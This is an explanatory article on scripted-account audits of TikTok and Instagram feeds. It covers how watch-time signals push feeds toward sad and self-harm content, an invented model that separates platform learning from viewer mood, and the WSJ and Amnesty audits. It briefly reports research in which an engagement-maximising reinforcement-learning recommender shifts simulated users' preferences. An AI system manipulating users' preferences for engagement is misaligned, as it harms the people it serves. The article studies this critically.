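# Scripted-account audits of TikTok and Instagram: how a feed drifts toward sad content when the account has no mood

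## How a video feed learns from watching, and two ways it can drift

TikTok and Instagram use software to pick a stream of short videos for each user. Journalists, advocacy groups and academics study these streams by running fake accounts and recording which videos arrive. The first page of Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) describes one such account, a program posing as a 13-year-old TikTok user, which watches a sad clip twice, moves on to the next and "doesn't feel anything". Amnesty and a technical partner, the Algorithmic Transparency Institute, wrote the program to rewatch videos about mental health. With each hour, more of the videos TikTok sent it showed young people crying or describing their suffering.

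A real teenager who spent those hours on the same feed might well end up sadder, and her sadness might change what she stopped to watch. A program has no mood, so its feed can change only because TikTok's predictions about the account change. A teenager's feed could turn sad because of the platform's predictions or her own mood, and telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how the feeds work.

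### How TikTok and Instagram choose the next video

Both feeds use a recommender system, which chooses the posts each user sees next by predicting what that user will watch. TikTok's published introduction to its system describes how it fills the main feed, called For You. The system gathers a large pool of videos that have passed moderation. It estimates how likely the user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip each one, and whether they will spend a certain amount of time on it. It combines these estimates into a single score for each video and sorts the pool from high to low. It then replaces videos that are too similar to their neighbours. Other rules apply along the way, such as one that excludes videos made by account holders under 16.

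TikTok does not give the formula for the score. The simplest version would be a weighted sum, *score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …*, where each *p* is the probability of one action and each *w* is the weight the company puts on it. With a sum like this, a video can rank high because the user is likely to finish it, even if they are very unlikely to like it. In an invented example, only finishing a video (weight 1) and liking it (weight 2) count. A user has a 40% chance of finishing a dance clip and a 5% chance of liking it, so the clip scores 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. The same user has a 55% chance of finishing a sad clip and a 1% chance of liking it, so that clip scores 0.55 + 0.02 = 0.57 and goes first.

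A new account has no history to predict from. TikTok (2023) explains that new users can pick categories of interest, such as pets or travel, and that anyone who declines gets a general feed of popular videos. The first likes, comments and replays then prompt an early round of personal recommendations. The system also uses other people's activity, so if someone else has engaged with two of the same videos as a user, it may predict that the user will engage with a third video that person watched.

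TikTok acknowledges that a system built this way can make a feed increasingly uniform. Its countermeasures include mixing in unfamiliar videos and generally not showing two videos in a row with the same sound or creator. Two sad videos in a row with different sounds and creators would still be allowed under that rule, although TikTok says it also wants to reduce repetitive themes.

Instagram chooses its short videos, called Reels, in much the same way. *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, a page that Instagram's parent company, Meta, updated in November 2025, describes a lightweight model that first cuts the candidates to about 100. Heavier models then predict what the user will do with each reel, and the system ranks the reels by a relevance score. The predictions include the chance that the user will watch for less than three seconds and the chance that they will watch more of the reel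 than 95% of the people who watched reels of the same length. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, wrote in *Instagram Ranking Explained* (2023) that most reels come from accounts the user does not follow. He listed resharing, watching to the end, liking and visiting the audio page as the most important predictions. Social Media Today reported that he later named watch time, likes and sends as the top three ranking signals.

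Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, divide the signals a feed learns from into two kinds. Explicit signals are deliberate messages to the platform, such as a like or a tap on "Not Interested". Implicit signals are by-products of use, such as how long a video plays, whether the user lets it run twice, and how fast the user swipes it away. A person can choose never to like anything, but can't use the feed without producing watch time.

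Outside researchers disagree about how much watching shapes the feed compared with other signals, such as likes and follows. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, found that following a creator changed the feed most. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found that watching had the strongest effect, especially when a video played for longer or more than once. But they used TikTok's website, and the company's records of their accounts mostly lacked the likes and follows, so their comparison may overstate the effect of watching. According to SocialMag's *TikTok : la Commission européenne accuse l'algorithme de violer le DSA* (2026), the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, also found that the For You feed gives watch time more weight than likes or shares. Its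 preliminary findings, dated 6 November 2026, said the feed gives "Not Interested" very little weight. TikTok calls the Commission's assessment fundamentally inaccurate, and the Commission has not yet made a final decision.

Neither company lists the user's mood among its signals. The lists are incomplete (TikTok says this of its own), and a platform could in principle infer mood from behaviour. Even then, a viewer's mood could affect the feed only by changing what she watches, skips and taps.

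### Two loops

The *system's estimate* is the platform's internal prediction of what an account will watch, and every new action on the account updates it. *Drift* is a rise over time in the share of a feed taken up by one kind of content, here sad or self-harm content. The feed of Dana, an imagined fifteen-year-old, can drift in two ways.

Dana opens a new TikTok account and picks no categories. One of the first popular videos she sees shows a girl crying in her bedroom. Dana finishes it and plays it again, mostly because she missed what the girl said. TikTok's system logs the finish and the replay and raises its prediction that she will watch similar videos. The next batch contains four of them, up from one in the first. Dana watches these with the same mild curiosity and finishes most of them. She has now finished more of these videos because TikTok showed her more, and the prediction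 rises again.

In this *estimate loop*, watching changes the system's estimate, the estimate changes the feed, and the feed changes what there is to watch. Dana doesn't change. If she would finish six in ten sad videos and four in ten of everything else on the first day, she would do the same on the tenth. The feed still shifts, because the system started with no data about her and has been collecting some, and because it puts the highest-scoring videos on top. Even a modest, steady preference can end up filling much of the screen with sad videos.

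The videos can also change Dana's mood. One evening, after a few sad clips, she feels lower than when she sat down. A video about loneliness comes up that she would have swiped away before dinner, but she keeps watching. The system records the extra seconds, raises its estimate, and shows her more videos like it, which lower her mood a little further. Her six in ten becomes seven, then eight. This is the *mood loop*: the feed changes the viewer's mood, the mood changes what the viewer lingers on, and that changes the feed.

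Dana's mood can affect the feed only through her watching and the system's estimate, so a real viewer caught in the mood loop is also in the estimate loop. The difference is that in the mood loop, the viewer's own response to a given video changes along the way. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction mathematically, but for a user's interests rather than mood.

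The mood loop is also still only an assumption about people. When Dana feels low, she might look for something funny, and that would slow the drift.

The platform's records would not show why someone replayed a video, because a replay out of curiosity and a replay out of misery are recorded the same way. Companies tend to interpret watch time favorably. In Arab News' *TikTok bets on ‘high-quality content’ as social media faces its ‘tobacco’ moment* (2026), Haya Barghout, TikTok's head of creators for the Middle East and North Africa, said that watch time matters because it can show that people are choosing to spend time with a video, though she added that quality is broader than one metric. According to SocialMag, the Commission treats watching a video for a long time as a possible sign of deep interest or even of psychological vulnerability.

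Asking viewers may not reveal which loop they were in. "Luis", a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, told Amnesty International that when he felt low, about 80% of his feed concerned mental health. This fits the mood loop, but he also described a mechanism that needs no change in mood. A video catches your attention, whether or not you like it, a similar one appears next time, and you watch it because it looks familiar. His recollection could also fit both loops running at once, or low periods that had causes outside the app and steered his viewing from the start.

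### What a script removes and what it keeps

A *scripted account*, which researchers also call a sock puppet, is a fake account run by software. The software follows a *watching rule*, fixed in advance, that determines which videos the account rewatches, likes or skips. Boeker and Urman describe their scripted account as a "virtual agent with scripted actions", and they built it so that they could vary one influence on the feed at a time.

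Scripted accounts usually follow simple rules. In one setup that Kaplan and colleagues used, software controls the TikTok app on a simulated phone. Throughout the session, it plays every video about a chosen topic, such as cooking, to the end and swipes past all others after a random interval of between 0.2 and 2 seconds.

A script like that can take Dana's place, with sad videos as its topic. When a sad clip arrives, the software recognises it by its labels and replays it. TikTok's system then logs the replay, raises its estimate and ranks the next batch accordingly, just as it would for Dana. But the script has no mood for a video to lower, so mood can't alter its next choice. If it replayed every matching clip on the first day, it still does so on the tenth, however bleak the feed has become. The mood loop therefore cannot explain any drift in the script's feed.

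Something outside both loops could also make a feed sadder, such as a burst of sad videos across the platform that week. Researchers check for this with a *control account*, which they run the same way but without favoring sad content. Kaplan and colleagues had theirs skip every video.

Scripted accounts are not neutral probes, though. Amnesty designed its accounts to simulate children and young people living with anxiety or depression, and had them rewatch sad videos because the designers assumed such a person would. The researchers therefore built a low mood into the viewing rule before the first video played, and unlike a real mood, it stays at the same strength until the account shuts down. Drift under this rule is evidence of how the system responds to someone who already watches like a depressed teenager. It can't show how a teenager comes to watch that way, or whether the feed contributed,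 because the rule assumes that behavior from the start.

Real users' moods probably influence the scripted account's feed in another way. TikTok bases some predictions on what similar users watched, and an account that replays sad clips will share a history with other accounts that do the same. Some of those accounts belong to unhappy people, whose viewing would then affect what the scripted account is shown.

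### Different evidence, different remedies

A researcher can demonstrate the estimate loop with some accounts, a watching rule and a control account. No human viewer is needed, and Amnesty used software partly to avoid exposing children to the videos it was studying. Studying the mood loop requires people who report how they feel as they scroll, and a record of what they saw and for how long. The order of events matters too, because someone who was already low when she opened the app may linger on sad videos even if the feed hasn't affected her mood. A cleaner design would randomly assign people to sadder or more cheerful videos, measure their mood, and then offer everyone the same fixed set to choose from. In that last stage the viewer's mood can vary while the feed stays fixed, which is the reverse of a scripted account.

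The remedies differ as well. The Commission wants TikTok to reduce the influence of watch time and give more weight to preferences that users state directly (Ion, 2026, *TikTok ar putea fi obligat să-și modifice algoritmul*). This would change the system's estimate. It should also weaken the mood loop, because Dana's mood reaches the feed largely through her watch time. But it wouldn't change how the sad videos that still arrive affect her. It also depends on her stating a preference. If feeling low draws her to these videos, she may be least inclined to press "Not Interested" on the evenings when it would help most.

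Other measures would target the viewer, such as a prompt to stop for the night or an offer of support after a long run of sad clips. They might help Dana a lot if the mood loop is strong, but very little if her feed drifted while her mood stayed level. Testing them would require human volunteers, because a script would keep following its watching rule whatever prompt appeared.

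## What a model predicts when mood cannot change

A small numerical model can show how far the estimate loop alone would shift a feed toward sad content, and how much a changing mood would add. Its numbers are all invented, so its percentages don't predict what TikTok or Instagram would show anyone. It can suggest which patterns to expect and which measurements could distinguish the two loops.

### A viewer who never changes

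Suppose that 5% of the videos in a new account's feed are sad, and call this share *s*. The account watches a fraction *a* of every sad video and a fraction *b* of every other video. A fraction of 1 means one full play, 0.2 means leaving after a fifth of the video, and 2 means watching it twice. All the videos are the same length. After each round of videos, the system works out what share of the account's watch time went to the sad ones:

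*r = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)*

It then moves the sad share of the next round 30% of the way from *s* to *r*.

Suppose a script plays sad videos twice (*a* = 2) and leaves all others a fifth of the way through (*b* = 0.2). If 5 of the first 100 videos are sad, the script watches 10 video-lengths of sad videos and 19 of the others, so sad videos take 10/29, or 34.5%, of the watch time. The model then moves the sad share of the feed 30% of the way from 5% to 34.5%, which gives 13.8%, or about 14 of the next 100 videos. The next three rounds are 28.2%, 43.6% and 57.1% sad. After ten updates the share is 93%.

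The script's rule never changes, but sad videos take up about a third of its watch time in the first round and 89% in the fourth. Someone who saw only the watch-time totals could mistake a feed offering more sad videos for an account that increasingly prefers them.

If *a* equals *b*, sad videos take the same share of watch time as they do of the feed, so the feed stays at 5%. Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, since doubling both leaves *r* unchanged. Dana, the imagined fifteen-year-old, finished six in ten sad videos and four in ten of everything else. If those rates are used as *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, this modest, steady preference shifts the feed slowly, from 5% sad to 7.4% after three updates and 17% after ten.

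In the model, whenever *a* is larger than *b*, *r* is larger than *s*, so the sad share keeps climbing towards 100%. TikTok's rules against repetition and a limited supply of sad videos would presumably stop a real feed somewhere below that.

### A viewer whose mood responds

Adding mood to the model introduces a variable *m*, which measures how low the viewer feels and starts at 0. After each round, *m* becomes half its old value plus half the sad share of the feed she has just watched. Her low mood raises *a* by 3*m* and does not change *b*.

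If she starts with no preference, *a* and *b* are both 0.2. The feed doesn't change in the first round because she isn't low yet. By the end of that round, *m* is 0.025, which raises *a* to 0.275. The system detects the extra seconds of viewing and raises the sad share from 5.0% to 5.5% and then 6.4%. The rise speeds up because each increase in the share lowers her mood further. After ten updates, a third of her feed is sad.

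| Viewer | Start | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates | 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, mood fixed (*a* = *b* = 0.2) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| No preference, mood responds | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.4% | 33.7% |
| Mild preference, mood fixed (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4) | 5.0% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 7.4% | 17.0% |
| Strong preference, mood fixed (*a* = 2, *b* = 0.2) | 5.0% | 13.8% | 28.2% | 43.6% | 93.0% |
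| Strong preference, mood responds | 5.0% | 13.8% | 28.4% | 44.4% | 94.2% |

For the first few rounds, the viewer with a responsive mood and no preference gets nearly the same feed as the one with a mild preference and no mood. After three updates, their feeds are within about a point of each other, and a real feed would vary by more than that from one day to the next. The feeds diverge only later, so a study that records them for only an hour could not distinguish the two viewers.

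The bottom two rows are the most relevant to the audits. Mood works just as strongly on the viewer who plays every sad video twice, yet it adds only 0.8 points after three updates, and the gap between the two rows stays below 2 points in all ten rounds. One reason is that adding 0.075 raises watching by more than a third when the starting value is 0.2, but by under 4% when it is 2. The other is that sad videos soon take nearly all of her watch time, and mood can't push *r* above 100%.

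A low mood could also have the opposite effect, if it leads the viewer to look for something funny. Suppose *a* falls by 3*m* instead of rising. After three updates, the feed of the viewer with no preference is 3.7% sad, down from 5%. The strongly leaning viewer's feed is 42.7% sad, against 43.6% with no mood at all. A script with a strong rule would therefore come within about a percentage point of both a person whose mood increases the drift and a person whose mood reduces it, so its agreement with a person would be very weak evidence about mood.

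### Four possible studies

A study can let the system's estimate update as usual or hold it fixed, and it can use viewers whose mood may change or viewers who have no mood, which gives four combinations.

| | No mood (a script) | Mood free (a person) |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimate free** (live feed) | How the system responds to a fixed watching rule | The drift a real user gets, with both loops running |
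| **Estimate frozen** (feed ignores what the viewer does) | Background change, such as a burst of sad videos across the platform | How exposure changes what a person lingers on |

The published scripted audits belong in the top left cell. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), a recent example, audited TikTok with agents that followed rules to decide which of 40 videos a day to watch and which to skip. A person scrolling her own account belongs in the top right cell.

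TikTok's engineers could freeze the estimate by no longer updating predictions for chosen accounts, but outside researchers can't. They could instead show volunteers a recorded stream in their own app, so the videos would stay the same whatever the volunteers did. They could also run tests without volunteers by replaying one viewing history on several new accounts to see what the system recommends.

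In the bottom right cell, the researcher sets the sad share of the feed, so it can't serve as an outcome. Researchers would instead need to record how long people watch each kind of video. In the invented model, a person with no preference raises her watching of sad videos from 0.20 to 0.33 after three rounds of a feed fixed at 5% sad videos, and to 1.51 if the feed is fixed at 50%. Testing a single feed would miss most of this, so researchers would need several groups with different amounts of sad content, including amounts found only in a badly drifted feed. Ethics boards might well refuse the highest amounts for teenagers.

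In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulate users whose preferences change and compare how those preferences shift under several recommenders. One recommender picks content at random, and they call the shift under it "natural", as an approximation to having no recommender at all. This is close to an estimate from a frozen feed, since nothing the user does affects what comes next. However, a random feed reflects the whole pool of content, whereas a researcher could choose any mixture for a frozen one.

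The simulated users' preferences also moved under the random feed, but they stayed fairly spread out and drifted away from the point to which the other recommenders drove them. A recommender built to please users in the moment pulled their preferences together somewhat, and one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time pulled them together much more. The reinforcement-learning recommender earned more engagement (7.49 against 5.71 on the paper's scale) but scored far worse (−1.09 against 2.01) when Carroll and colleagues judged its choices by the preferences users would have developed under the random feed. They chose a set-up that gave the long-run recommender a reason to manipulate users, and they say the results may not carry over to real people. Even so, preferences can change without a recommender, so a study of mood needs a comparison group watching a fixed feed,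 and can't simply measure how far each person has moved since the start.

### Why subtraction can mislead

With the four cells filled, subtracting a scripted account's drift from a person's seems to give the part of the person's drift that is due to mood.

After ten updates, the live feed of the viewer with no preference is 33.7% sad. A script with her starting habits gets 5.0%, so mood appears to explain the 28.7-point difference. A person whose feed the researcher has frozen at 5.0% is also 28.7 points below the live feed, and this difference is credited to the system's estimate. Each loop therefore seems to explain the entire drift, and the two parts add up to twice the actual drift.

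Each subtraction correctly shows how much drift disappears when one factor is removed, but the drift can't be divided into a percentage caused by each. It disappears if her mood cannot change and also if the system cannot learn, because mood makes her linger, and lingering changes her feed only if the system acts on it. For the viewer with the strong preference, the same method attributes 0.8 points to mood and 39.4 to the estimate after three updates, even though her mood affects her watching exactly as much as the other viewer's does.

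The part due to mood also depends on when it is measured. For that second viewer, it is 0.8 points after three updates, 1.7 after six and 1.1 after ten. A researcher who stopped on a different day would report a different effect for the same person and platform.

The comparison also misleads when the script and the person start with different habits. Subtracting the result for a strong script (43.6%) from the result for a person with no preference and a responsive mood (6.4%) makes mood appear to reduce the drift by 37 points. Audits use strong rules because they produce clear results quickly, but few real teenagers play every sad video twice and skip nearly everything else. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, describes a similar conflict in research on other kinds of content. Automated audits found that blindly following recommendations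 leads to more partisan, conspiratorial or false content, but studies of real users' browsing suggest that people mostly reach such content by other routes.

It seems better to measure how the system responds to watching and how people respond to sad content separately, then combine the results. Scripts with several watching rules, mild as well as strong, would show how the system changes a feed after a given pattern of watching. Giving people fixed feeds would show how their watching changes after a given amount of sad content. Together, the two curves predict the feed of someone whose watching and feed affect each other, and researchers can check the prediction against real volunteers. If the volunteers' feeds turn out sadder than predicted, the model is missing something.

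The method might miss a second way that mood affects the feed, because it assumes that mood reaches the system only through the viewing signals that a script also sends. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) covers systems that try to infer a user's mood, for example from changes in how long she browses, and choose content to suit it. A platform that did this could respond to changes in Dana's habits as well as to the habits themselves. A script with a constant rule would never trigger that response, so the curve measured with scripts would be wrong for her.

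### What the published models say about each loop

Researchers have built much fuller models of feedback between recommenders and users. Almost all of them concern interests or opinions, so their results apply to mood only by analogy. The results differ on whether a feed drifts at all when the user stays the same, which matters for the audits.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to distinguishing the two loops. In its "individual" loop, recommendations change the person, such as her opinion on a political issue. In its "feature" loop, recommendations change only what the system observes about her. One example is viewing time, which depends on what the system has already suggested, whether or not the person's interests change. Pagan and colleagues add that several loops can run in one system and produce "coupled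 behavior", which is the problem with subtraction described above.

They then simulate each loop alone, with 1,000 users and a single item that the system either recommends or doesn't. The individual loop polarises users. Those who start out interested see the item, become more interested and see it again, while the others lose interest. The feature loop, which runs through the system's estimate of users' interest, makes that estimate more accurate, contrary to what the invented model would suggest. At the start, the system underestimates one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error disappears over 50,000 steps of observing clicks.

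The difference arises because Pagan and colleagues' system records the percentage of recommended items that the user clicked, while the invented model uses the sad videos' share of total watch time. Showing an item more often doesn't inflate the click percentage, but showing more sad videos raises their share of watch time. A system that divided watch time by the number of videos shown would get 2 and 0.2 in every round for the script, however many sad videos were in the feed. Its feed might still turn very sad, since the script watches those videos ten times as long, but it would settle at a level set by that preference. The choice of measure therefore determines whether the estimate loop ends once the system has learned the preference or escalates until something stops it.

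Jiang and colleagues first isolate the other loop by having the system serve one item over and over, so only the person can change. Under mild conditions, her interest in the item eventually strays without limit from where it began. They then give the system 100 items to choose from, five at a time, for 5,000 steps. Her interest in an item rises or falls a little after she sees it, depending on whether she clicks. A system with perfect knowledge of her interests drives them to extremes faster than two systems that must learn by trial and error. Random recommendations also drive them to extremes, but most slowly. The system with perfect knowledge has nothing left to learn, so the drift in that case comes entirely from changes in the person. More accurate predictions would not protect a viewer whose mood responds to her feed, and might make the drift worse.

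Continual random exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items worked best in that simulation. The growing supply limits how often any one item can appear, which helps because the model treats items as independent. But a hundred different sad videos may well affect a viewer's mood much as one video played a hundred times would, and in that case new items would give little protection.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, criticise the independence assumption and build a model in which a user's reaction to one item also affects the system's estimates for similar ones. The model separates the system's estimate of the user's preferences from her true preferences. The two differ only because she becomes a little keener on items that the system already scores highly and a little cooler on the rest. A number γ, between 0 and 1,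 sets the strength of this drift. They prove that the system's estimate has no stable resting point, so it becomes more extreme with each update. In simulations with 100,000 items, the system became steadily more likely to show "problematic" content to users with an initial taste for it, even when such content made up 0.1% of the pool. The system reached this content through ordinary items that resembled it.

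In the proof by Kalimeris and colleagues, the size of each update is proportional to γ. If γ were zero, the expected update would be zero too, so the estimate would stay where it was and the feed would stop drifting. In the invented model, by contrast, the feed can drift from 5% to 93% even when the viewer's habits are fixed. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that the system already predicts the user correctly, apart from the drift. A new account breaks that assumption because the system starts with no data on the user. In a summary of this research, Facebook (2021) asked what happens when a system amplifies interactions that don't reflect what the user really wants, a question the scripted audits bear on. It also asked what happens when the user's preferences shift, which the proof addresses.

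A script's sad feed has two possible explanations. The system may be learning an unusual viewer's habits, and then the sad share should rise and level off. Or it may be showing the account more sad videos and mistaking the extra views that result for greater interest. The share should then keep rising, and a mild rule should eventually produce nearly as sad a feed as a strong one. A short audit with one strong rule can't distinguish the two explanations. A longer audit with several rules might, although a platform's limits on repetition could make the share level off in the second case too.

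Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations, with about 37,000 users in each of two groups. They chose users who had been seeing a lot of borderline nudity, averaging more than 25% of the videos they saw over a week. For one group, the system cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. Over three weeks, those users saw less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment is unusual because it involved real people on a live feed, but it measured exposure and engagement, so it doesn't establish whether the users' preferences had drifted in the first place.

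*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) presents a more recent model, inspired by TikTok's For You page, with a setting that makes a simulated person behave almost like a script. Each user has an opinion between −1 and 1 on some topic and watches a video for longer when its stance is on her side. The longer she watches, the more the video moves her opinion. The system learns from likes, average watch time per showing and what is popular with everyone. A "susceptibility" number, λ, sets how far videos can move her opinion. When λ is zero, her opinion never changes, so her tendency to watch a given video doesn't change either. Comparing a run with λ at zero to one with a nonzero λ would show how a script differs from a person within a single model.

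Davidson and Ye report runs with λ at 0.9 and 0.2, each with 500 users and 1,000 steps. The effect on opinions was much smaller at 0.2 but similar in kind. At 0.9, with a system that strongly favoured its highest-scoring content, a mostly neutral population became 69% more extreme on their measure, while opinions in an already polarised population moved closer together. The direction of the change depended on the starting point, which is another reason not to apply results from a strongly leaning account to a teenager with no particular leaning.

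All these models leave out some of what a sad viewer might do. She might close the app. *Stay or Stray* (2026) lets the number of users who come back depend on how well the system serves them, but holds their preferences fixed, and notes that the joint evolution of user behaviour and the system's parameters "remains largely unexplored". She might look for videos without the recommender, as the users in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) can. Or she might notice the feed's effect on her and cut back. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that users who consume less recommended content can limit or prevent unwanted shifts in their opinions while still benefiting from the platform. It is less clear that a person who already feels low would manage to cut back.

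*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated user with fatigue, emotion and changing preferences, for testing recommenders over long periods. The researchers fit its behaviour to logs of real interactions and report that it comes closer to real behaviour than simulators that only prompt a language model. It could fill the "mood free" column of the four studies cheaply and without exposing anyone to sad videos. But such logs don't show why someone watched, so the simulator's moods are partly its designers' assumptions. A drift that appeared only with those moods switched on would show what the assumptions imply, and experiments with people would still be needed to test whether real viewers behave that way.

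## Automated accounts that follow a fixed watching rule

The *Wall Street Journal* ran more than 100 scripted accounts on TikTok in 2021, and Amnesty International ran 40 in 2023. In both investigations, the accounts could signal an interest only by how they watched. One of the Journal's accounts ended up with a feed almost entirely about sadness and depression. Amnesty's accounts also drifted, but less far. Amnesty had several accounts follow each of four watching rules, so readers can roughly judge how much the result depends on the rule and how much on chance.

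### The Journal's accounts

The Journal gave each account an age, a location and a set of interests. It never told TikTok about the interests, according to *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*, a summary by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation. According to the technology news site 9to5Mac, which quoted the newspaper's video report, software checked every video in an account's feed for hashtags or images that matched the account's interests. When it found a match, it stopped scrolling to watch, and it replayed some of the matching videos.

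The account kentucky_96 had sadness and depression as its interests. Its feed began with popular videos on many subjects. The 15th video, just under three minutes in, was a 35-second clip about losing people, which the account played twice. The next sad video, about a breakup, came 23 videos later. The account also kept watching video 57, about heartbreak, and video 60, about emotional pain.

About 80 videos and 15 minutes in, TikTok began sending more videos about relationships. This was a reasonable guess from what the account had watched so far, but it was too broad. The account swiped past videos about missing an ex or holding a partner's interest, and paused on videos about mental health, depression and anxiety. After 224 videos and about 36 minutes of watching, videos about depression and mental health struggles outnumbered those about relationships. From then on, 93% of the videos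 TikTok showed the account were about sadness or depression. (The strongest rule in the invented model also reached 93%, but that is a coincidence, since nobody fitted the model to TikTok's data.)

The first replay helps explain the speed. The replayed clip was one of the first 15 videos, or 7% of the feed. Its two plays lasted 70 seconds, and the account had been running for less than three minutes before it began, so the clip made up more than a quarter of the account's watch time by then. A system that uses watch time would have had an unusually clear signal from a single video.

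IRE (2021), an association of investigative journalists, summarised the Journal's conclusion as follows: TikTok needs only one piece of information to work out what a user wants, which is how long the user lingers. The experiment shows that lingering can be enough. It can't show that lingering matters more than likes or follows, because the accounts never used those, so it is compatible with Boeker and Urman's finding that following a creator changed the feed most.

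The Journal reported that TikTok fully learned many of the accounts' interests in less than two hours, and some in less than 40 minutes. The feeds narrowed from popular videos on any subject to less-viewed videos about each account's interests. A burst of sad videos across the platform is therefore unlikely to have produced kentucky_96's feed, since accounts with other interests would have received them too. Judges of an IRE award noted that the accounts collected hundreds of thousands of videos and thumbnail images, which the reporters analysed with machine-learning tools.

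Even so, the 93% figure describes one account. Another account with the same interests might have been shown its first sad video later, or fewer early on, and drifted more slowly. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*, TikTok told the newspaper that the Journal's bots did not represent real users.

### When the Journal switched the rule

In December 2021 the Journal published a second investigation, on videos about weight loss and eating disorders. Psychiatry Redefined, a psychiatry education site, reported that 12 of the accounts posed as 13-year-olds and at first spent time on videos about alcohol, gambling and weight loss. The reporters then changed the rule so that the accounts watched only weight-loss videos, and TikTok immediately showed them many more.

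The accounts watched about 255,000 videos, and 32,700 of them, or 13%, matched a list of hundreds of weight-loss keywords. The Daily Universe, Brigham Young University's student newspaper, quoted the Journal as saying that the weight-loss videos arrived between October and early December. The 13% isn't comparable with kentucky_96's 93% because it includes the period before the switch, when the accounts were also watching other subjects, and because a keyword search misses videos whose descriptions don't mention weight loss.

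It is also unclear how many accounts the word "immediately" applies to. Psychiatry Redefined described the switch as happening to the accounts in general, but The Verge's *WSJ's deep dive into eating disorder rabbit holes on TikTok* (2021) described a chart of one account that changed abruptly.

The switch is closer than kentucky_96 to the situation of Dana, the imagined teenager whose mood falls after dinner, because the accounts' watching changed partway through, as hers would. A reporter made that change by editing the rule. The result suggests that if a low mood made Dana linger on different videos, her feed could quickly change to match. The experiment did not test the rest of the mood loop.

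TikTok announced changes to make its recommendations more varied on 16 December 2021, the day before the Journal's article appeared, and The Verge suggested that the newspaper's findings might explain the decision. The Journal therefore tested an earlier version of the system than Amnesty did in 2023. By October 2023, TikTok was telling Amnesty that it had systems to limit repeated videos on topics such as misery, hopelessness and sadness.

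### Amnesty's four watching rules

Amnesty ran its accounts in June and July 2023 with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute and AI Forensics, a group that audits algorithms. Software operated TikTok's Android app and intercepted the data between the app and TikTok's servers, so the researchers had a record of every video TikTok sent. They gave each account a random birthday in May 2010, which made its listed age 13, the youngest TikTok allows in most countries. TikTok automatically made the accounts private.

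Twenty accounts simulated teenagers in the United States and ran on devices there. Another 20 simulated teenagers in Kenya. The researchers created these in a different country, then connected them through a virtual private network that made their devices appear to be in Kenya. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before they finished, possibly because of the network. The researchers analysed the remaining 11 along with the 20 US accounts, 31 in all.

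Each account ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. This matches TikTok's 60-minute daily limit for users under 18, which they can choose to exceed. When a technical fault cut a session short, the researchers ran another, so that each account was active for roughly ten hours. They tried to run all the groups on the same dates, at the same times and from the same place, because the recommender system probably uses this information.

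The accounts never liked, commented, searched or followed anyone, partly so that the study wouldn't promote harmful videos to other people. If a video's description contained a term from the account's list, the software played the video twice. It skipped everything else. The lists differed between the four groups:

- The *narrowing* accounts simulated a child who engages with increasingly extreme videos. They began with a broad list of 150 terms related to mental health. Halfway through, the researchers replaced it with a narrow list of 64 terms that they had linked in trial runs to openly depressive or self-harm content.
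- The *broad* accounts used the list of 150 terms throughout.
- The *mixed* accounts used the same 150 terms plus 480 general-interest terms, on subjects such as animals, comedy and travel.
- The control accounts used only the 480 general-interest terms.

The main measure was the percentage of videos in a feed whose description or hashtags contained one of the 150 mental-health terms. The table shows how this percentage changed in each group. Each group had five accounts in the US. In Kenya, TikTok suspended some accounts, which left the groups uneven in size, with only two narrowing accounts.

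| Group | US feeds with a listed mental-health term | Kenyan feeds with a listed mental-health term |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Rose, then fell after the switch on day five | Rose, then stayed steadier after the switch |
| Broad | Peaked between days five and eight | Rose over the first five to eight days |
| Mixed | Under 1% of all videos | 0.4% to 1.4% |
| Control | 2% to 4% in three of the five accounts | 0.6% to 0.7% |

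### How far the feeds drifted

Between days five and eight, 40% to 55% of the videos in the US narrowing and broad groups contained a listed term, averaged across accounts. In the US broad group, four of the five accounts passed 60% on some days, while the fifth stayed below 45% throughout.

The accounts also drifted at very different speeds. Some reached a first peak after 500 to 600 videos, in their second or third hour. Others took 1,500 to 2,000 videos, and one didn't peak until the eighth day. All five accounts in the US broad group followed the same rule and had the same age and country, and none of them had a mood. The differences presumably came from chance, such as how many sad videos appeared in the first hour and whether their descriptions contained a listed term.

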